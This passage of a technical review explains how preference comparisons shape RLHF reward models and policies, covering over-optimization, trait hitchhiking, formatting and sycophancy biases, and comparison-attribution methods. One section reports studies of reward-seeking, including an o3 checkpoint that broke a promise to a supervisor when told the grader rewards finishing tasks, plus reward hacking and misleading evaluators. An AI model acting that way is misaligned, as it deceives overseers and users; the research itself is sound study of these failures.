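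GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo a uniform shrinking of the gaps, but it would also magnify any noise in the scores. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, so experiments are needed to check whether it holds in practice. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of true human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons between responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing its rankings.

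| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. Those figures come from only half a dozen reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy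 does harm. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

Tracing has to account for the policy as well as the reward model, because a comparison's effect depends on both. The same trouser comparison could cause a habit in one chatbot and have no effect on another trained with the same reward model.

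### When the score rises and quality falls

The reward model's accuracy matters more the longer training runs. In over-optimization, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2022. They treated one large reward model as the truth, used its labels to train smaller reward models, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The true score rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true score with the formula d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score reached before the decline.

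Those models are old, but Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2025. With enough training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the true reward directly, and sometimes it fell. The reward models that gave the worst results were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's own.

Geodesic's toy model suggests one reason the damage can come late in training. Suppose honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.8, because some of them fail, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the policy first learns to make honest attempts, and cheating takes over only with further training. An investigator who checked an early version of the policy would find nothing wrong, even though the flaw in the reward was there from the start.

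Over-optimization complicates explanations through training data because it can occur even when every comparison is correct. Raters may reasonably prefer an explanation of a café's dress code over a one-line reply. A reward model could learn from such comparisons to reward length, and the policy could then pad its answers far beyond anything the raters saw. Removing those comparisons might well reduce the padding, so they are causally responsible for it. But since they are correct, the better remedy would probably be to add comparisons in which raters reject padded answers.

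### How a habit reaches other prompts

In the one-logit policy, an update on one prompt leaves every other prompt alone. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them. After a small update on a response y to prompt x with advantage A, the log-probability of a response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by roughly

η · A · [ ∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′) ].

The term in brackets is a dot product, which is large and positive when the same changes to the parameters would make both responses more likely. Rewarding relaxed advice about a coffee shop could therefore make relaxed advice about a job at a bank more likely, even if the developers never used a prompt about banks. Rewarding the responses that the policy sampled can also make similar responses more likely, even if the policy never sampled them.

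An update also reinforces everything about a response, including features that the reward model ignores. Suppose the jeans answer opens with a compliment, the other two don't, and compliments have no effect on the score. In the table of repeated updates, the share of answers with a compliment would then rise from 25% to 74% after eight updates. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. They show that one update changes the average level of a trait by

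Cov( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x), s(x, y) ),

where s measures how much of the trait a response has. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. It holds for any trait that one can read off the text, because a given text has the same trait whichever policy wrote it.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user about the answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. They then measured how the model responded to wrong hints on 512 fixed questions. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint, and the covariance closely tracked this rise. The model and task were very simple. Still, developers who rewarded only correct arithmetic would have ended up with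 a model that deferred to users' errors.

There is also evidence that rewarded behavior spreads to other tasks in larger models. OpenAI added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness to its usual reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, and that training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended task). Bad behavior can spread too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ones. ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, covered in a later section, are an example of spread in a deployed product.

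The data responsible for a bad answer may therefore concern a different subject and a different quality from the answer itself. If compliments became more likely because they appeared alongside the jeans answer, the responsible comparisons are the ones that favoured jeans over leggings, and searching the data for compliments would miss those comparisons.

### Models that act on what they think earns reward

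In the process described so far, a reward affects the policy only by reinforcing responses the policy sampled. A sufficiently capable model might also form beliefs about what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on these beliefs.

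A model that wants to help users and a model that wants to please its grader behave identically when users and grader agree. To distinguish these motives, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy adopts the style that the grader rewards in its own documents, the grader has more influence than the users. Simple imitation can't explain this result, because the documents describe only preferences and never show a model acting on them.

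They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as the run progressed, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

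The measurement also gave the expected result on models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, against 33 in the original model. The measurement was less reliable on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to favour users, where it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the explanation also suits them because it doesn't fault their measurement.

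The increase during training was observed in a single run at one company. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3 checkpoints that the developers had published from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no such effect. This is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the recipe didn't suit it. The two models' training may also have differed in ways that affected the results. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference between the o3 and Olmo 3 results.

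Both studies concern rewards that a program checks automatically. Neither shows that training on human comparisons makes a chatbot seek reward. A model can learn to exploit a reward model, as one of Anthropic's does, but Anthropic trained it to do that for research.

If ordinary RLHF produced reward-seeking, tracing a bad answer to comparisons would become much harder. The documents in the o3 experiment changed how often the model broke its promise without changing any reward. Similarly, a chatbot might recommend leggings because something in its pretraining text suggested that raters like a casual tone. Retraining without the trouser comparison might then leave the advice unchanged. The chatbot might also give an answer it had never sampled in training, because it predicted that the grader would approve. The search for responsible data would have to include whatever taught the model about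 its grader, most of which probably isn't in the comparisons.

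## How comparison data sets the reward of a new response

Suppose the reward model scores the leggings answer above one recommending a plain shirt. No comparison in the training data contains the question about the coffee shop, so the difference in scores has to come from features that each answer shares with responses that raters did judge.

### A reward that adds up features

A typical reward model ends with a simple calculation. The network turns a prompt and a response into a feature vector, φ(x, y), which may contain thousands of numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them:

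r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

Here θ stands only for the weights of the last layer, one for each feature. Assume for now that training changes these weights and leaves the features alone. For comparison i, the feature difference Δ_i is the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The reward gap that the model gives to this comparison, its margin, is m_i = θ · Δ_i, and the comparison adds −log σ(m_i) to the loss. Gradient descent on that loss moves the weights by an amount proportional to

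σ(−m_i) Δ_i.

So the comparison pushes the weights along its feature difference with a force of σ(−m_i), the probability the model assigns to the response the rater rejected. The force is 0.05 when the margin m_i is 3, 0.5 when it is 0 and 0.95 when it is −3, so comparisons that the model still gets wrong push hardest.

Take a reward model with a single feature, which is 1 if an answer recommends casual clothes and 0 if it doesn't. Thirty comparisons set a casual answer against a formal one. Raters preferred the casual answer in twenty of them and the formal answer in ten, so Δ_i is +1 twenty times and −1 ten times. Training stops moving θ when

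20 σ(−θ) = 10 σ(θ),

which gives e^θ = 2 and θ = ln 2, about 0.69. At that point each of the twenty pushes up with a force of 1/3, each of the ten pulls down with a force of 2/3, and both sides total 6.67.

This model scores any casual answer 0.69 above any formal one, whatever the question. But the twenty comparisons may have been about weekend trips and the ten about offices. A feature that describes only the occasion wouldn't help the model learn that the preference depends on the occasion, because it cancels like any offset that depends only on the prompt. The model needs a feature that combines clothing style with occasion, such as casual clothes for a formal occasion.

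The reward gap of 0.69 (ln 2) reproduces the raters' two-to-one split, but reinforcement learning can produce a much stronger preference. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a casual answer over a formal one by exp(ln 2/0.1), which is 1,024.

### Dividing a reward among comparisons

If raters had preferred the casual answer all thirty times, θ would grow without limit. Developers can prevent this with an L2 penalty, which charges the model for large weights. With N comparisons, training then minimises

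(1/N) Σ −log σ(θ · Δ_i) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so λθ equals the average push from the comparisons. Dividing by λ gives

θ = (1/λN) Σ σ(−m_i) Δ_i.

The weights are therefore a sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by the force that the comparison still exerts when training ends. For two responses a and b to a new prompt x, it follows that

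r(x, a) − r(x, b) = (1/λN) Σ σ(−m_i) Δ_i · [ φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) ].

Each term in this sum comes from one comparison, and the sum exactly equals the reward gap. A comparison contributes a lot if it still exerts a strong force and its two responses differ in the same way as a and b. The comparison about casual trousers could add to the gap between leggings and a shirt. A comparison about tax could also add to it, if the rater preferred the chattier reply and the leggings answer is chattier too.

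*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proves this kind of decomposition for neural network classifiers. Its formula has 1/(2λn) in front because its penalty lacks the factor of ½. The proof also applies to learning from comparisons, which amounts to classifying feature differences. The layers below the last one can be arbitrarily complex, but the last layer must have the L2 penalty, and training must get very close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

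Reward models seldom meet these conditions, since developers often stop after one or two passes through the data. For a network that is already trained, Yeh and colleagues fit a new last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original's outputs. On a small image dataset this took less than a minute, and the copy's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's. But each training item's weight then depends on how far the copy's output still differs from the original network's, rather than on how far the model's prediction differs from the label, which makes it harder to tell what the label contributed.

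The size of a contribution is easy to misread even when the decomposition is exact. With the penalty, θ splits among the thirty comparisons about clothes as follows.

| λ | θ | Contribution of each of the twenty | Contribution of each of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | +0.13 | −0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | +1.13 | −2.20 |

A weaker penalty barely changes θ but makes the contributions about ten times larger, and most of them cancel. Deleting one of the ten at λ = 0.01 would raise θ by about 0.1, not 2.2, because all the other contributions would change too. Estimating the effect of removal therefore requires different mathematics.

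The paper's tests mainly used image classifiers. In one, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures, then corrected labels in order of the force each picture exerted. This uncovered as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the retrained classifier was more accurate. One would expect this to work, because the model's prediction usually disagrees with a wrong label. The result is less direct evidence that the contributions explain a particular score.

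The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method is also limited because it depends only on the features in the last layer. Comparisons also change those features during training. The decomposition gives a comparison no credit for teaching the network to tell casual clothes from formal ones.

### Planting a preference for lists and bold text

Researchers can test whether comparisons set the reward by changing the comparisons and training again. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), using models that are now old. They took response pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted those that contained bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. In further runs, they added a few pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted response always marked as preferred. They then tested each reward model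 on 200 new pairs for each format, which also differed only in formatting.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the original data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The linear model suggests that only comparisons whose responses differ in formatting matter here, and after the deletions the planted pairs were the only ones left. Although they made up less than 1% of the data, these few hundred pairs all shifted the reward in the same direction, with no other pairs to offset them. The same number would probably have had less effect in a dataset where thousands of ordinary pairs differed in formatting and raters' choices were mixed.

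Zhang and colleagues also ran what amounts to a retraining test on natural data. A reward model trained on all the pairs scored the bold version higher 89% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. When they deleted every pair with such formatting and retrained, the figures were 49% and 52.5%. This is good evidence that the formatted pairs caused the preference, although the deletion removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Differences of a few points in these figures mean little, since two reward models trained after apparently the same deletion preferred bold text 57.5% and 49% of the time.

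To test the effect on the policy, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B models against several of these reward models. After DPO on the policy's own responses, all the policies used more bold text and lists than before, even with the reward model trained without planted pairs. The planted pairs made the increase larger.

Their longer runs are harder to interpret. The initial SFT model used bold text in 0.4% of its responses. Training it with a reward model that had learned from both kinds of planted pairs raised the share to 22.7% with PPO and 26.9% with repeated rounds of DPO. They also list two models that other developers had earlier trained from the same starting point without planted pairs. Those used bold text in 7.9% (PPO) and 41.5% (repeated DPO) of their responses, but their reward models had learned from larger datasets that contained other formatting preferences. These figures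 therefore can't isolate the effect of the small number of planted pairs.

### When a feature stands in for quality

Ordinary comparison data can contain imbalances that nobody planted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection that developers of many open reward models have used. When only one of the two responses had a list or similar structure, the structured one was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

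They then tested four reward models trained on Skywork. They used a language model to rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They also asked people to judge 100 such pairs for each feature. The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time.

The 65.5% and 89.5% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the reward models exaggerated the preference for structure. The second figure is how often the structured version scores higher, by any margin. A reward model that had learned a weight of 0.64 for structure, which exactly matches the 65.5%, would score the structured version higher in every pair that differed only in structure. The percentages in the formatting experiment have the same limitation. Testing whether a reward model exaggerates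 would require comparing the size of its reward gaps with the share of people who prefer each response.

The results for jargon and vagueness are more troubling because the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of those pairs. Responses with jargon did slightly better in the training data, yet people seem to like jargon much less when nothing else changes. This is probably because jargon often accompanies expertise, so raters who reward the expertise also increase the reward model's weight on jargon. Every one of their choices may be correct, in which case an investigator looking for bad labels would find none.

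Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by fine-tuning them on new comparisons. Each paired the original preferred response with a rejected response that GPT-4o had rewritten to exaggerate one of the features. The average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with nearly all of the improvement coming from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, increases they attribute to overcorrection. The experiment shows that comparisons can change these preferences, but not that the original comparisons created them. It also didn't include training a policy.

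Length has the same ambiguity as jargon. Zhang and colleagues found that in about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which balancing the data by length made reward models depend less on length but also made them less accurate overall. Their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer answer. The paper also cites a finding that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the comparisons, as one would expect from the factor of 1,024 in the clothes example. Even without comparisons, rubrics can make responses longer, because they mostly give credit for what a response includes and a longer response tends to meet more of their criteria.

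### Do raters reward flattery?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted a linear reward to 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public data. For each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, they had GPT-4 record which response had more of it. They found the weights by logistic regression, with a prior that pulls them towards zero much as a penalty does. The fitted reward predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

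No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. This part of the study covers only what raters chose.

Sharma and colleagues separately examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for answers that endorsed the misconception and answers that corrected it. The reward model scored the endorsement above a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsements, because the corrections gave no reasons, while each endorsement was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The endorsements usually lost to corrections that explained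 the mistake, but they still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The evidence about the policy is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they said they liked. Both results involved the same reward model, but the procedures, starting models and prompts differed. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

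In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked whether raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. They used a language model to rate how much each response agreed with the user's claim and to judge whether the claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. Many of the positive differences involved valid claims, where agreeing is right. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

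Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. It does weaken the claim that raters generally like to see users flattered, but a difference of 10.6 points could still have a large effect on a policy. Among the pairs in Anthropic's data that differed in agreement, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time. If agreement were the only feature, its weight would be 0.35, and the best policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. The true weight may be lower, since agreeable responses probably differ from others in ways that raters also like. But as the researchers themselves suggest, a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones could learn to reward agreement in general, even from sensible choices.

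AI judges may favour agreement more than people do. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model with readable weights, trained on choices made by Gemma, an open model from Google. Gemma's instructions came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive.

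The most detailed evidence about the policy comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The tests covered abandoning a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with the user's opinions, and flattering users who ask for personal advice. After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training, which used DPO or a variant. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. In Olmo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most (by 11.7 points) in the final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

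The preferred responses in these models' comparisons were, on average, slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones by an internal measure. So a bias in the comparisons doesn't guarantee much change in the policy. The comparisons could still be part of the reason that preference training didn't remove a habit the models had learned in SFT. Much of the SFT data also came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training. It is an open question whether the results extend to large deployed models such as GPT-4o, whose flattery a later section covers.

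### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, whose features this section has so far taken as given. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the biases that come with those features. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same comparisons, and their top answers were still "Love" and "Freedom", respectively.

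The underlying language models differed in the same way. When words were ranked by the probability each model gave them, words like "success" ranked higher in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama than in the corresponding versions of Gemma.

To see whether comparisons could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, then stopped changing. In runs with up to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data made the final gap smaller, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to overcome most of it. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

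The linear decomposition suggests how this can happen. A comparison contributes to a new reward gap through the dot product between its feature difference and that of the new pair, and the base model largely determines which texts have similar features. Few comparisons are likely to involve a direct choice between the two words, but one about leaving a secure job might lie close to "freedom" in one network and to neither word in another. If training stops early, the final rewards also partly reflect the network's initial scores.

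These were one-word answers, the effects were of medium size, and Christian and colleagues trained no policies with their reward models. The result still matters for tracing. If the leggings answer scores well because of the base model, a search through the comparisons will still return the most similar ones, and they may look convincing. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons, but from a different base model, can help check for this. If the gap between the scores for leggings and the shirt disappears or changes sign, the comparisons alone don't explain it.

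### Training twice on the same comparisons

Two reward models can disagree even if they share both the comparisons and the base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same dataset, each with its own scoring layer on a shared, frozen Gemma 2B. The variance of their rewards for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 means the rewards typically differ from their average by about 2, which would be a large reward gap. Part of this variation has no effect on which response gets the higher reward, because these were raw rewards and each model has its own arbitrary offset for each prompt.

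If the features are fixed, the linear last layer has an L2 penalty and training runs to completion, the loss has a single minimum and the random seed doesn't matter. Without the penalty, the comparisons determine the weights only in directions along which some compared pair of responses differs. The weights keep their random starting values in all other directions, so reward models trained with different seeds should disagree most about responses unlike those in the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports this pattern, and even more disagreement when the base models were pretrained with different seeds. Each policy became closely tuned to the reward model that trained it, and the reward models disagreed more as training went on.

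Geodesic's simulations suggest that reinforcement learning may add randomness of its own. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), runs with three different seeds on the same data produced models with different political leanings. DPO generally made the outcome less sensitive to the seed.

The effect of removing a comparison has to stand out from this variation to count as evidence. Suppose that removing the trouser comparison and retraining lowers the score of the leggings answer by 0.5. If retraining on all the comparisons with a new seed changes the score by 0.5 about as often, the drop is not evidence that the trouser comparison mattered. An investigator therefore needs several runs on the full data to learn much from a single run without the suspected comparisons.

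### Misleading and missing information

Comparisons mislead a reward model when they shift its weights so that a bad answer scores higher. A different problem arises when the training data doesn't distinguish the bad answer from a good one. If no pair of responses differs in whether the clothes suit the workplace, the penalty keeps the weight on that feature at zero, and reinforcement learning doesn't train the policy to get this right more or less often. Developers can fix this by collecting more comparisons.

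More comparisons don't help if the reward model never receives the information it needs to judge them. Suppose raters read a story and then choose between two arguments about what happened in it, but the reward model sees only the arguments. Even if the raters choose correctly every time, the reward model can learn only what correct arguments tend to sound like, so a confident argument for the wrong answer may score just as well.

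This problem undermined a well-known result from the 2025 conference paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them more accurate. In one of its tasks, a policy had to answer a question about a long story and argue for its answer. Other researchers later examined the code and found that the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, usually too little to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all during reinforcement learning. A policy trained this way chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for it.

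The same researchers repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model that could read and reason about the whole story, and gave the story to the reward model too. The learned reward and accuracy rose together. When they restored the cuts, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell during training as it had originally, so the change of model or the added reasoning must account for part of the difference. They tested only one setting and used no human evaluators, so they haven't ruled out that RLHF can teach models to mislead.

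One of the original study's authors replied that the limits were realistic, because raters rarely have time to check a long article and developers often cut long texts to save computation. This is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that can't check everything, but a weak one for the policy's side of the experiment. A policy that had never seen the relevant part of the story couldn't have answered honestly, however well the reward model judged its answers.

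Tracing such a failure back to comparisons would lead to examples in which raters preferred a confident argument to a hesitant one. Those labels might all be correct, in which case changing them would make the reward model worse. An investigator can check for missing information by giving new raters exactly what the reward model receives, even if that leaves out the story or cuts the prompt short. If the raters can't tell the good answer from the bad one either, the developers need to change what the reward model receives before they change the comparisons.

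## Explaining a response by similar training comparisons

Suppose misleading comparisons did raise the reward of the leggings answer. Finding them by hand is impractical, because the reward model learned from 44,800 comparisons. Liu and colleagues presented a method for finding them, XRLHF, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. It selects the comparisons that most resemble a bad answer in the reward model's feature space, reverses their effect on the reward model, and trains the policy further.

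### How the method selects comparisons

The method relies on the reward's linear form, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Training raises the margins m_i = θ · Δ_i, so Liu and colleagues reason that the feature differences Δ_i have high rewards when treated as feature vectors. A response whose feature vector resembles some of these differences should then have a high reward too, and the method explains the response by the comparisons that produced those differences.

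This suggests two ways to search. One is to find the nearest neighbours, the comparisons with the smallest distance ‖Δ_i − φ(x, y)‖. The response's reward differs from a neighbour's margin by at most ‖θ‖ times that distance, so the closer the neighbour, the more tightly its margin constrains the reward.

The other way is to write the response as a mixture of feature differences (a convex combination),

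φ(x, y) = Σ w_i Δ_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1.

Multiplying both sides by θ gives r(x, y) = Σ w_i m_i, so the mixture reproduces the reward exactly, no matter how far away its members are. But many different mixtures can produce the same vector.

Liu and colleagues combine the two by looking for a mixture of nearby comparisons. All possible mixtures of the feature differences form their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. A response outside the hull isn't a mixture of anything in the data, so the method replaces its feature vector with the closest point in the hull, its projection p. Ideally it would then find the set S of comparisons that can be mixed to give p and whose distances from p have the smallest sum. Trying every subset of 44,800 comparisons is impossible, so the method uses a greedy search:

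1. Find p by solving a quadratic program over all the comparisons.
2. Rank the comparisons by the distance between Δ_i and p.
3. Add the nearest remaining comparison to S.
4. Solve a linear program to check whether some mixture of the comparisons in S equals p. If none does, return to step 3.

The search's proven worst-case running time grows as N^4.5 for N comparisons, or about 10²¹ operations here. That worst case assumes the search has to add nearly every comparison, but in practice it stops much earlier. The proof covers only the running time, not whether the search finds the best set.

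### An example with four comparisons

An example reward model has two features, how casual the recommended clothes are and how friendly the tone is. It learned from four comparisons. In the first two, raters preferred the more casual of two replies about trousers and the friendlier of two thank-you notes. In the other two, they preferred a slightly more casual and friendlier reply about a weekend trip, and a more formal and reserved one about office clothes. With a small L2 penalty (λ = 0.043), training gives both features a weight of 0.5.

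| Comparison | Feature difference | Margin | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Thank-you note | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| Weekend trip | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Office clothes | (−1, −1) | −1.0 | 3.61 |

Let the leggings answer have the feature vector (3, 2) and so a reward of 2.5. This vector lies outside the hull, and the closest point inside is p = (2, 1), which has a reward of 1.5. Projecting the answer onto the hull therefore discards 1.0 of its reward before the search for an explanation begins.

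The search adds the weekend trip first and the trousers second, but no mixture of those two gives (2, 1). It then adds the thank-you note and stops, because two-thirds of the trousers vector plus one-third of the thank-you vector is (2, 1). The weekend trip remains in S with a weight of zero. Leaving it out would have reduced the sum of distances, so the greedy search missed the best set even in this example.

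The same thing should happen often in real reward models, because most responses' feature vectors probably lie outside the hull in a space with thousands of dimensions. The projection of such a vector lies on the hull's surface, and usually only one mixture gives a particular point on the surface. Step 1 has already found that mixture, so the search can only add nearby comparisons with zero weight.

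### Explaining a gap instead of a score

The method compares the features of one response with the difference in features between two responses. Adding the same vector to every response's features can therefore change its explanations, even though this has no effect on preferences. In the example, adding (−4, −3) lowers every reward by 3.5, so the feature differences, the reward gaps and the best policy stay the same. But the leggings answer moves to (−1, −1), the same point as the office comparison. The method would then explain a recommendation of leggings by a single comparison in which raters preferred formal clothes.

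OPT and Pythia, two of the three model families in Liu and colleagues' experiments, add the same learned vector to every feature vector in their final normalisation step. This vector cancels out when one feature vector is subtracted from another, so the training comparisons can't determine it.

The remedy is to explain the gap between two responses to the same prompt. If an answer recommending a plain shirt has the features (1, 1), the leggings answer differs from it by (2, 1), whatever constant the network adds. Two-thirds of the trousers comparison and one-third of the thank-you comparison then add up to the whole reward gap of 1.5. The examples are then also of the same kind as the thing explained, as they were in the method's forerunners. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) explained a decision, such as a choice of medical treatment, through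 earlier decisions. It treated the distance from the hull as a measure of extrapolation and rejected any action too far outside. Liu and colleagues' method has no such cut-off, so it returns an explanation even for a response unlike anything in the comparisons.

A mixture can reproduce the gap exactly without identifying its cause. The equation r = Σ w_i m_i follows from linearity alone and holds for any weights θ, including those of a reward model that never trained on these comparisons. *SimplEx*, the method that introduced this kind of mixture in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), doesn't need its examples to come from the training data. A doctor could use it to understand a model's prediction in terms of patients they know, which may help the doctor but wouldn't show that those patients caused the prediction.

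In the small example, it is easy to remove each comparison in turn, retrain with the same total penalty, and see how this affects the gap between leggings and the shirt.

| Comparison removed | Weight in the mixture | Reward gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.50 |
| Trousers | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| Thank-you note | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Weekend trip | 0 | 1.11 |
| Office clothes | Not selected | 3.39 |

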